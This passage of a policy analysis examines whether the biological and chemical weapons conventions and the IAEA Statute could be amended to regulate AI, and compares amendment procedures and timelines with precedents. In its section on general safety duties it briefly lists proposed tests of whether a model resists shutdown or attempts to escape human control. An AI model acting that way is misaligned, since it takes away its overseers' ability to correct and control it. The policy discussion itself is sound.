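The duty is harder to apply across borders. Article IV covers a party's own territory and other places under its jurisdiction or control. If a developer in one country runs a model for a user in another, and the user makes a weapon in their own country, the user's government has the clearest duty to stop them but may have no power over the developer. The duty is even harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot recall them. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute, observes that the risks from open-source biological models belong to no single state,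 and suggests that this might push rival governments to cooperate.

Governments that want safeguards can therefore legislate now. The parties could also issue an agreed statement that Article IV and its CWC equivalents extend to AI models, which would make inaction harder to defend. They would need an amendment or a protocol only to bind every government to the same detailed standard, such as a specific test that each developer must run before releasing a model.

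### Declaring models and admitting inspectors

The BWC does not require parties to declare even their high-containment laboratories, so it cannot be read to require them to declare AI models. The parties could add a form on biological AI models to the yearly confidence-building measures by decision. Like the existing forms, it would be voluntary. Governments already propose additions to these measures. In August 2026, for example, Russia pressed the Working Group to consider its proposed measure on military laboratories abroad, as CBW Events reports.

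The CWC is closer to what supporters of AI inspections want, but its declarations cover chemicals and the places that make or handle them. A party must also declare any laboratory or other facility used since 1946 mainly to develop chemical weapons. A computing centre devoted to designing nerve agents would presumably count, although a government that owned one would be unlikely to report it. An ordinary data centre would not count, even if some customers used it for chemistry.

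Challenge inspections are an exception to the rule that inspectors go only to chemical sites. Under Article IX, a party that suspects a violation can request one at "any facility or location" in another party's territory, which could in principle include a data centre. No party appears to have used this right. Inspectors might learn little about a model, because the Verification Annex lets the host protect sensitive information by covering equipment and logging off its computers, and they could not examine the model without access to those computers.

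A standing duty to declare AI models and admit inspectors would therefore be new in both conventions. States could not create it through the CWC's simplified procedure, because a new category of inspection is not a technical matter. They would have to amend the convention or write a protocol.

Governments would also have to decide what to declare. A rule based on the size of a computing centre would be fairly easy to check, but specialised biological models can be much smaller than general chatbots, so the rule would miss some of the models that matter most. A rule based on what a model can do would catch more of them but would depend on tests that governments have not agreed on. In August, India asked for any verification under the BWC to apply to all parties in an "equal and non-discriminatory manner". A declaration rule for AI could meet that condition on paper, since it would bind every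 party, but most of the work would fall on the few countries with large AI companies.

### What the IAEA Statute would allow

Under Article II of the Statute, the Agency exists to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve a military purpose. Its functions under Article III follow from that purpose and include supplying material, training scientists, setting safety standards and applying safeguards. Article XII gives inspectors broad access, but they use it to account for nuclear material and to check that a project meets its peaceful-use and safety conditions, according to the text from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

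Suppose an AI company built a reactor to power its computers. Under the country's safeguards agreement, IAEA inspectors could check the reactor and its fuel. If the country also had an additional protocol and the computers stood on the same nuclear site, inspectors could enter the computer building. But they would be looking for undeclared nuclear work and would have no right to examine the AI models.

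Two provisions of the Statute look more flexible. Article III lets the Agency apply safeguards to "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" when the parties ask. The words "in the field of atomic energy" appear only in the next clause, on requests from a single state, so a lawyer could argue that, without any amendment, two governments with an AI treaty might ask the IAEA to verify it. Article XX defines source material to include uranium and thorium, and lets the Board of Governors add "such other material" as it determines.

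Neither phrase is likely to be enough. The International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on the World Health Organization ties an organisation's powers to the purposes its founders gave it, and the IAEA's purposes concern atomic energy. Article XII describes safeguards in terms of reactors, irradiated materials and fissionable products, which makes little sense for software. The Board cannot turn computer chips into a source of nuclear fuel by designating them as one. Under Article XVII, disputes about the Statute go to the court if the members involved cannot settle them, so a member that objected could take its case there.

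An amendment would need to add AI to the Agency's objectives in Article II, its functions in Article III and its inspection rights in Article XII. The amended Statute would only empower the Agency. Each state would still have to sign an agreement specifying the models or facilities covered, what the state had to report and what inspectors could see.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges most states to sign an agreement accepting IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. No equivalent treaty exists for AI, so governments would have to write one or rely on states to volunteer for inspection. They could instead put a direct duty to accept inspection into the Statute. That duty would bind even members that had not accepted the amendment, so it would probably meet much more resistance. A separate treaty requiring states to accept AI inspections could just as easily name a new inspectorate as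 the IAEA. In that case, amending the Statute would be worthwhile only if states particularly wanted the IAEA to do the work.

Members could also argue about who pays. Under Article XIV, they share the cost of safeguards, except for what the Agency can recover under particular agreements. Unless the amendment changed this, all 182 members would help pay to inspect AI companies in a handful of countries.

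The Agency can already address some uses of AI in nuclear work. It can set safety standards for AI that helps run a reactor, but under Article III they bind a state only for projects the Agency assists or where the state asks for them. Article XVI also lets it make agreements with related organisations, so it might advise a new AI agency on inspection without a change to its mandate.

### General AI safety duties

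Many proposed AI rules have nothing to do with these weapons. Examples include limits on the size of training runs, tests of whether a model resists being shut down, and reports of accidents involving AI agents. The amendment articles do not restrict what an amendment may contain, so the parties to the BWC could in theory add a chapter of such rules. But the convention would then cover two unrelated subjects, and its diplomats and small secretariat have no particular expertise in AI. Pacific Forum considers the BWC too short of resources to fulfil even its present remit.

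Some duties would fall only partly within the conventions. A rule that developers must test every new model for dangerous abilities might cover help with pathogens or toxic chemicals, cyberattacks and attempts to escape human control. The BWC could deal with the pathogens and the CWC with the chemicals, but neither could sensibly deal with the rest. A developer would prefer one set of tests under one authority, which is a practical argument for a separate AI treaty even where the existing conventions could contribute.

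Governments have so far taken up the military uses of AI in other forums. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024, and a group of government experts has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to a United Nations report.

### Who has proposed what?

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean a new organisation. OpenAI's leaders wanted an international authority, modelled on the IAEA, that could inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, and noted that only member states could create it. Neither proposed amending the IAEA Statute.

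In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the declaration unexpected, since the United States had rejected the BWC protocol in 2001. The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan to go with it, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

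On 15 December 2025 the United States held a lunchtime event in Geneva to explain the idea. One of the three questions on the flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their confidence-building forms, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and investigate biological incidents, and screen DNA orders. The Trench reports that he also said AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", but did not connect verification to AI when he returned to it in his last paragraph. His colleagues avoided a question about how anyone would know that AI verification worked. The American delegation had not submitted a working paper on the idea to that month's BWC meetings.

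The Trench's account is openly sceptical, but the missing paperwork supports it. The proposal would use AI to check compliance with the BWC and contains no duty for AI developers. Whether it needed an amendment would depend on the data it used. Software that reads public reports and the forms that states already submit needs no new legal authority, but a system that required governments to hand over laboratory records would need a binding text. In the Working Group the following August, the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", so it does not seem to have a binding text in mind.

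SIPRI (2026) also treats AI mainly as a tool for carrying out the convention. It examines how AI and distributed ledgers (shared records that are hard to alter secretly) could strengthen the rules against biological weapons, and discusses human oversight and unequal access to the technology. States could try many of these uses by joint decision or on their own.

Most work on AI as a danger has been expert advice. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the BWC's support unit run a series of briefings for diplomats. UNIDIR's *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025) dealt with AI tools for designing molecules and organisms, and its *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026) dealt with general-purpose systems. In August 2026, UNIDIR and the support unit held two more discussions alongside the Working Group, partly on how to design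 a lasting scientific advisory body (UNIDIR, 2026). Khotcholava wants measures under the BWC to cover AI along with threats to agriculture and materiel, a goal states could pursue by several legal routes.

The Working Group's draft would let the new scientific body set up temporary groups on particular subjects, and AI would be an obvious subject. The OPCW's scientific advisers formed a similar group on AI in 2025, after a 2024 conference in Morocco on what AI could do for the CWC.

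Lewis comes closer than most to calling for an amendment. He does not regard AI as a weapon in its own right, and thinks governments should ask what they need to add to existing agreements such as the BWC. But he doubts that the UN is the place to begin, because every additional participant makes agreement harder. He would start with the major nuclear powers.

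## How likely and how fast would an AI amendment be?

Suppose a group of governments wants every state to declare large AI training runs on its territory and to admit inspectors to the data centres where they take place. None of the three treaties requires this, so in early 2027 the group proposes the same amendment to each. Under the CWC, the United States or Russia would almost certainly vote it down. Under the IAEA Statute, it would need about five years after adoption to take effect, even if governments accepted it unusually quickly, and the states with the largest AI companies could then leave the agency. Under the BWC, it might eventually take effect, but mainly among states with few large training runs to declare.

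### Where the United States, China and Russia stand

On 22 September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Four days later, after a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he would rather not combine AI efforts with China. *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes his reason, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," which would also apply to admitting inspectors.

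His administration has still made some smaller arrangements with China. At the September summit, the two countries agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They were to use a November dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and set up direct alerts (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). None of these reports mentions declarations or inspectors.

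China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That is a much weaker commitment than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. When China ratified the CWC, it warned against the abuse of challenge inspections, and it would probably have similar worries about AI inspections.

Russia's position is clearest on autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, met in Geneva in November 2026. A clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the parties weakened the mandate for these talks on the last night. They replaced "protocol" with "instrument", and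 they replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" because Russia would not accept "negotiate". Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but The Straits Times had also expected Russia and the United States to resist binding rules (*US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, 2026).

### The amendment under the IAEA rule

No member could stop the proposal from reaching the General Conference in September 2027 if the Director General circulated it by about mid-June. Having a text ready by then would be difficult. Members took less than two years to settle the 1970 amendment but 22 years to settle the 1999 one, and both dealt only with seats on the Board.

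The United States, China and Russia would have three of the 182 votes. If every member voted, they would need 58 more votes to defeat the amendment. They might get them, because many governments value the Agency for its help with nuclear power and medicine and would not want a quarrel over AI to damage it.

If the conference adopted the text, 122 governments would have to accept it. The 1970 amendment received about 69 acceptances in 32 months, and at that pace 122 would take about four years and eight months. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which requires states to cut their use of hydrofluorocarbons (refrigerant gases that warm the climate), took almost exactly as long to reach 122 ratifications. The 122nd was China's, in June 2021, going by the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). An AI amendment accepted at the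 same pace would take effect in about May 2032.

Those are two of the better precedents. The IAEA's 1999 amendments have stalled simply because 61 members did nothing, and an AI amendment could stall the same way.

Once in force, the amendment would bind all 182 members, including the United States, but members can leave the Agency. If the United States and China both left, the inspectors would lose access to most of the largest AI developers. An American threat to leave would probably come much earlier, while other governments were still deciding how to vote.

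Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a different president would be in office for most of the acceptance period. Current American policy is therefore a better guide to the vote in 2027 than to what the United States would do in 2032.

### The amendment under the CWC rule

The sponsors would first need 65 parties to ask for an Amendment Conference within 30 days. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI in September 2026, while the United States abstained. Even if all twenty supported the conference, the sponsors would need 45 more parties.

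If they did, the conference could open 60 days after the Director-General circulated the text, and the amendment could be defeated that same week. The Senate's 1997 condition bars the United States from abstaining, and under present policy it would vote no. Russia has refused even to "negotiate" on autonomous weapons and could easily vote against inspections of computing centres. Iran or any other party could do the same.

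A change of policy in Washington and Moscow would remove the immediate problem, but every state that voted yes would still have to ratify. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, adopted its Kigali Amendment by consensus in 2016. The United States ratified it in October 2022, and Malta became the 172nd party to do so in December 2025, according to IIR's *Malta joins global effort against climate change as 172nd country to ratify*. After nine years, about 26 of the protocol's 198 parties had still not ratified. If the CWC's rule had applied and all the parties had voted yes, even this popular amendment would not be in force.

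If the last ratification did arrive, the AI duty would bind all 193 parties, and a party that objected would find it hard to justify leaving. A CWC amendment would therefore give the sponsors the strongest result of the three, but it is also the least likely to succeed.

### The amendment under the BWC rule

The natural place to agree on the text would be the BWC's 2027 Review Conference, where any delegation could block consensus. The United States, Russia and Iran have each held up the Working Group's draft, which would only set up further talks on verification. The CCW meeting is probably the best guide to what would happen, because its parties also decide by consensus and two large opponents blocked the majority there.

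Supporters who agreed on a text outside the conference would still need 95 acceptances. The Kigali Amendment reached that number in the first half of 2020, less than four years after its adoption. Some governments have no large training runs and would have nothing to declare, so they might accept the AI duty readily, or they might not find time for it in parliament.

The amendment would bind only the states that accepted it. On current policy, the United States and Russia would not, and it is uncertain whether China would. The 95 states could still learn something by testing declarations and inspections on each other, much as states with little nuclear industry have adopted the IAEA's Additional Protocol. But the inspectors would have no access to most of the companies that prompted the amendment.

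### Does the record only show that few states tried?

This forecast relies on few cases. IAEA members have approved five amendments in about 70 years, BWC parties have considered one, and CWC parties have considered none. Governments may have wanted few changes, in which case the record would be weak evidence of how they would handle an amendment on something that frightened them.

That objection is partly right. Nobody has tried to amend any of the three treaties in response to a danger that most governments considered urgent, so we don't know how quickly they would act. But low demand doesn't explain the whole record. Groups of IAEA members campaigned for a larger Board for decades, and the amendment they obtained has still not entered into force. In 2018 and 2021, majorities of those voting in the OPCW wanted new rules enough to win bitter votes on them, and they used decisions because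 an amendment would have failed. So governments have probably left some amendments unproposed because they could see that they would fail.

Other treaties offer better evidence of what happens when governments do want a change. Three recent amendments took effect, two of them within about two years:

| Amendment | Adopted | Condition for taking effect | In force | Time taken | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
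| Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material | July 2005 | Two-thirds of the parties (102 of 152) | 8 May 2016 | Nearly 11 years | Parties that accept it |
| Kigali Amendment | 15 October 2016 | 20 parties, but not before 1 January 2019 | 1 January 2019 | About 26 months | Parties that accept it |
| International Health Regulations | 1 June 2024 | None, except for states that reject it in time | 19 September 2025 | Under 16 months | All parties except those that reject it |

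These cases don't show how often amendments succeed, because they include only successes. None of them bound a state that refused, whereas amendments to the IAEA Statute and the CWC can bind such a state. An opponent could stay out, so it had less reason to block the amendment for everyone else.

### Why the nuclear security amendment took eleven years

The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is the closest of the three to the AI case, since it added real security duties and needed two-thirds of the parties. The original convention mainly protected nuclear material in international transport. According to the IAEA, the amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and to material used, stored or moved within a country, and required states to criminalize smuggling and sabotage. UNODC (2016) reports that the parties adopted the amendment unanimously.

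The amendment also had unusual political help. Mondaq's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* credits the fear of global terrorism and the Nuclear Security Summits, where national leaders discussed securing nuclear material. The last summit took place in Washington in March 2016. Nicaragua's acceptance met the threshold for entry into force on 8 April, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016).

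There is some political support for acting on AI. American industry leaders have called for a coordinated slowdown, and Trump and Xi discuss the subject when they meet. But the nuclear amendment required each government to guard its own sites, with IAEA help only on request. Governments would have to accept much more under an AI amendment with foreign inspectors, and if it had less political support, it would presumably take longer than eleven years.

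### Why the Kigali Amendment was faster

The negotiators at Kigali set a very low threshold for entry into force. Under the clause quoted in Open Climate Data's *Kigali Amendment*, the amendment would take effect on 1 January 2019 if 20 parties had ratified it by then, or otherwise 90 days after the twentieth ratification. IISD's *Kigali Amendment Enters into Force Bringing Promise of Reduced Global Warming* reports that Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago took the total past 20 on 17 November 2017. By the end of 2018, 65 parties had ratified.

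Russia, China, India and the United States ratified between October 2020 and October 2022, after the amendment was in force. Under a two-thirds rule, it would not have entered into force until May 2022.

The low threshold alone doesn't explain why the large countries joined. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and the Montreal Protocol already had a fund to help developing countries switch. The amendment also changes the protocol's rules on trade with countries that haven't joined, but according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2016), that change takes effect only in 2033, which gave latecomers plenty of warning.

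With AI, a company that gives up a large training run can't buy a harmless substitute that does the same job. Trump's remarks also suggest that he wants to protect the American lead. Trade pressure might work, since large training runs need advanced chips. But the United States controls much of the chip supply and already uses that control against China, so a coalition without the Americans would have less leverage than the Kigali parties had.

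### Why the health rules were the fastest

The International Health Regulations are the World Health Organization's binding rules on outbreaks. Under Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, cited in a European Union document on the 2024 amendments, changes take effect for every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation in time. States had ten months to do either after the formal notice in September 2024, and the amendments took effect two months after that deadline.

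Agreeing on the text took longer than bringing it into force. The United States proposed a package in January 2022, and other governments followed with more than 300 submissions. The version that the World Health Assembly adopted by consensus in June 2024 was far smaller. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger way to check compliance, but they got a committee that helps states cooperate and cannot enforce the rules.

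Eleven states rejected the result, including the United States, Germany, Canada and Israel. Seven of them said they needed parliamentary approval first, so their rejections may be temporary. The U.S. rejection seems to have been political.

A mandatory inspection clause would have been an obvious thing to remove from a text like this. If it had stayed in, the United States could have avoided it by sending a letter.

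Governments can choose how many parties must accept an amendment before it takes effect, and they still set high thresholds. A January 2026 amendment to a convention on compensation for nuclear accidents would excuse countries without reactors from contributing public money. The text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026) requires every party to accept it before it takes effect for any of them. This is understandable, since the countries that keep paying would have to cover a larger share.

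### How these times compare with the pace of AI

AI can change a great deal while governments wait for ratifications. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency gains were reducing the computing needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. Even the health amendments took more than 15 months to enter into force. At the estimated rate, the same capability would need only about a tenth as much computing after 15 months.

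A number in the treaty text could go out of date just as fast. Suppose the sponsors defined a large training run as one that uses at least 10^26 computing operations. By the time the amendment took effect, a developer might need only 10^25 to train an equally capable model, and its government would not have to declare that run.

Even a slow amendment could create a general power to inspect AI developers, which could still be valuable in 2032 whatever AI systems look like by then. The details of whom to inspect and what to test would have to be set through a quicker procedure.

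### Technical annexes

The sponsors could put the duty in the main text and the computing threshold in an annex open to technical change, as the CWC does with its Schedules. An uncontested change to the CWC's annexes takes up to about a year, and the contested change of 2019 took 600 days. If efficiency improved at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same capability would need only about a twentieth of the computing after 600 days. An AI annex would therefore need shorter deadlines, or a standing committee with authority to revise the threshold.

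The drawback is that governments would be accepting a duty without knowing how far it might later extend. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations changes one digit, but it might bring dozens more companies under inspection. A state that hosted those companies could reasonably argue that the change was not technical. Governments might also refuse to ratify the main text unless they could veto changes to the annex, and such a veto would defeat the annex's purpose.

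### Tacit acceptance

Under a rule like the WHO's, an amendment would bind governments that never replied, and only those that objected would have to act. This would address neglect, the main reason the IAEA's 1999 amendments have stalled.

It would not overcome opposition, because the states with the most to hide could still object. It is also hard to reconcile with constitutions that require a parliamentary vote on new duties. Governments that needed more time might reject every amendment as a precaution, as several did with the health rules.

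None of the three treaties has such a rule for its main text, so states would have to use the existing amendment procedure to add one. The WHO's members faced a mild version of this problem in 2022, when they agreed to cut the waiting period for future amendments from 24 months to 12. The old waiting period still applied to that change, so it did not take effect until 31 May 2024.

### Provisional application

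States can also apply an amendment provisionally, before it takes effect for them. Spain applied the Kigali Amendment provisionally from January 2022, according to the Ozone Secretariat, and completed its acceptance in June 2023. Under an AI amendment, willing governments could start declaring training runs on the day they adopted the text, and inspectors could gain some experience while parliaments decided whether to ratify it.

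Provisional application is fragile because a state can usually end it more easily than it can leave a treaty. Iran has twice let inspectors use the Additional Protocol's powers without ratifying it, and both times it later stopped. A new government might end provisional inspections just as an AI developer reached a result it wanted to keep secret. Some countries also can't provisionally apply a treaty that conflicts with their existing law, and a duty to open private companies' computers to foreign inspectors might well conflict with it.

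### A new treaty with a low threshold

A separate treaty could avoid the amendment articles of the older treaties. If it copied the Kigali threshold, the twenty countries that called for an AI oversight body would be just enough to bring it into force. They could negotiate outside any forum that works by consensus, and Løvold argues that supporters of rules on AI weapons now have to do the same.

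The members would have to pay for a new inspectorate or persuade an existing organisation to lend one. They would also take on duties that their larger competitors had declined. Because the treaty would cover few of the biggest training runs, companies might move their data centres to countries outside it. The members could restrict trade with those countries in response, but this would work only if the members supplied something AI developers needed, such as chipmaking equipment.

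An agreement between the United States and China would need only two governments to agree and would cover far more of the largest training runs. The two countries arranged their incident channel at one summit in September and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. But they could do this quickly because neither had to open a data centre to the other. They could also abandon an agreement as quickly as they made it, and other countries would have no say in the rules or access to the findings.
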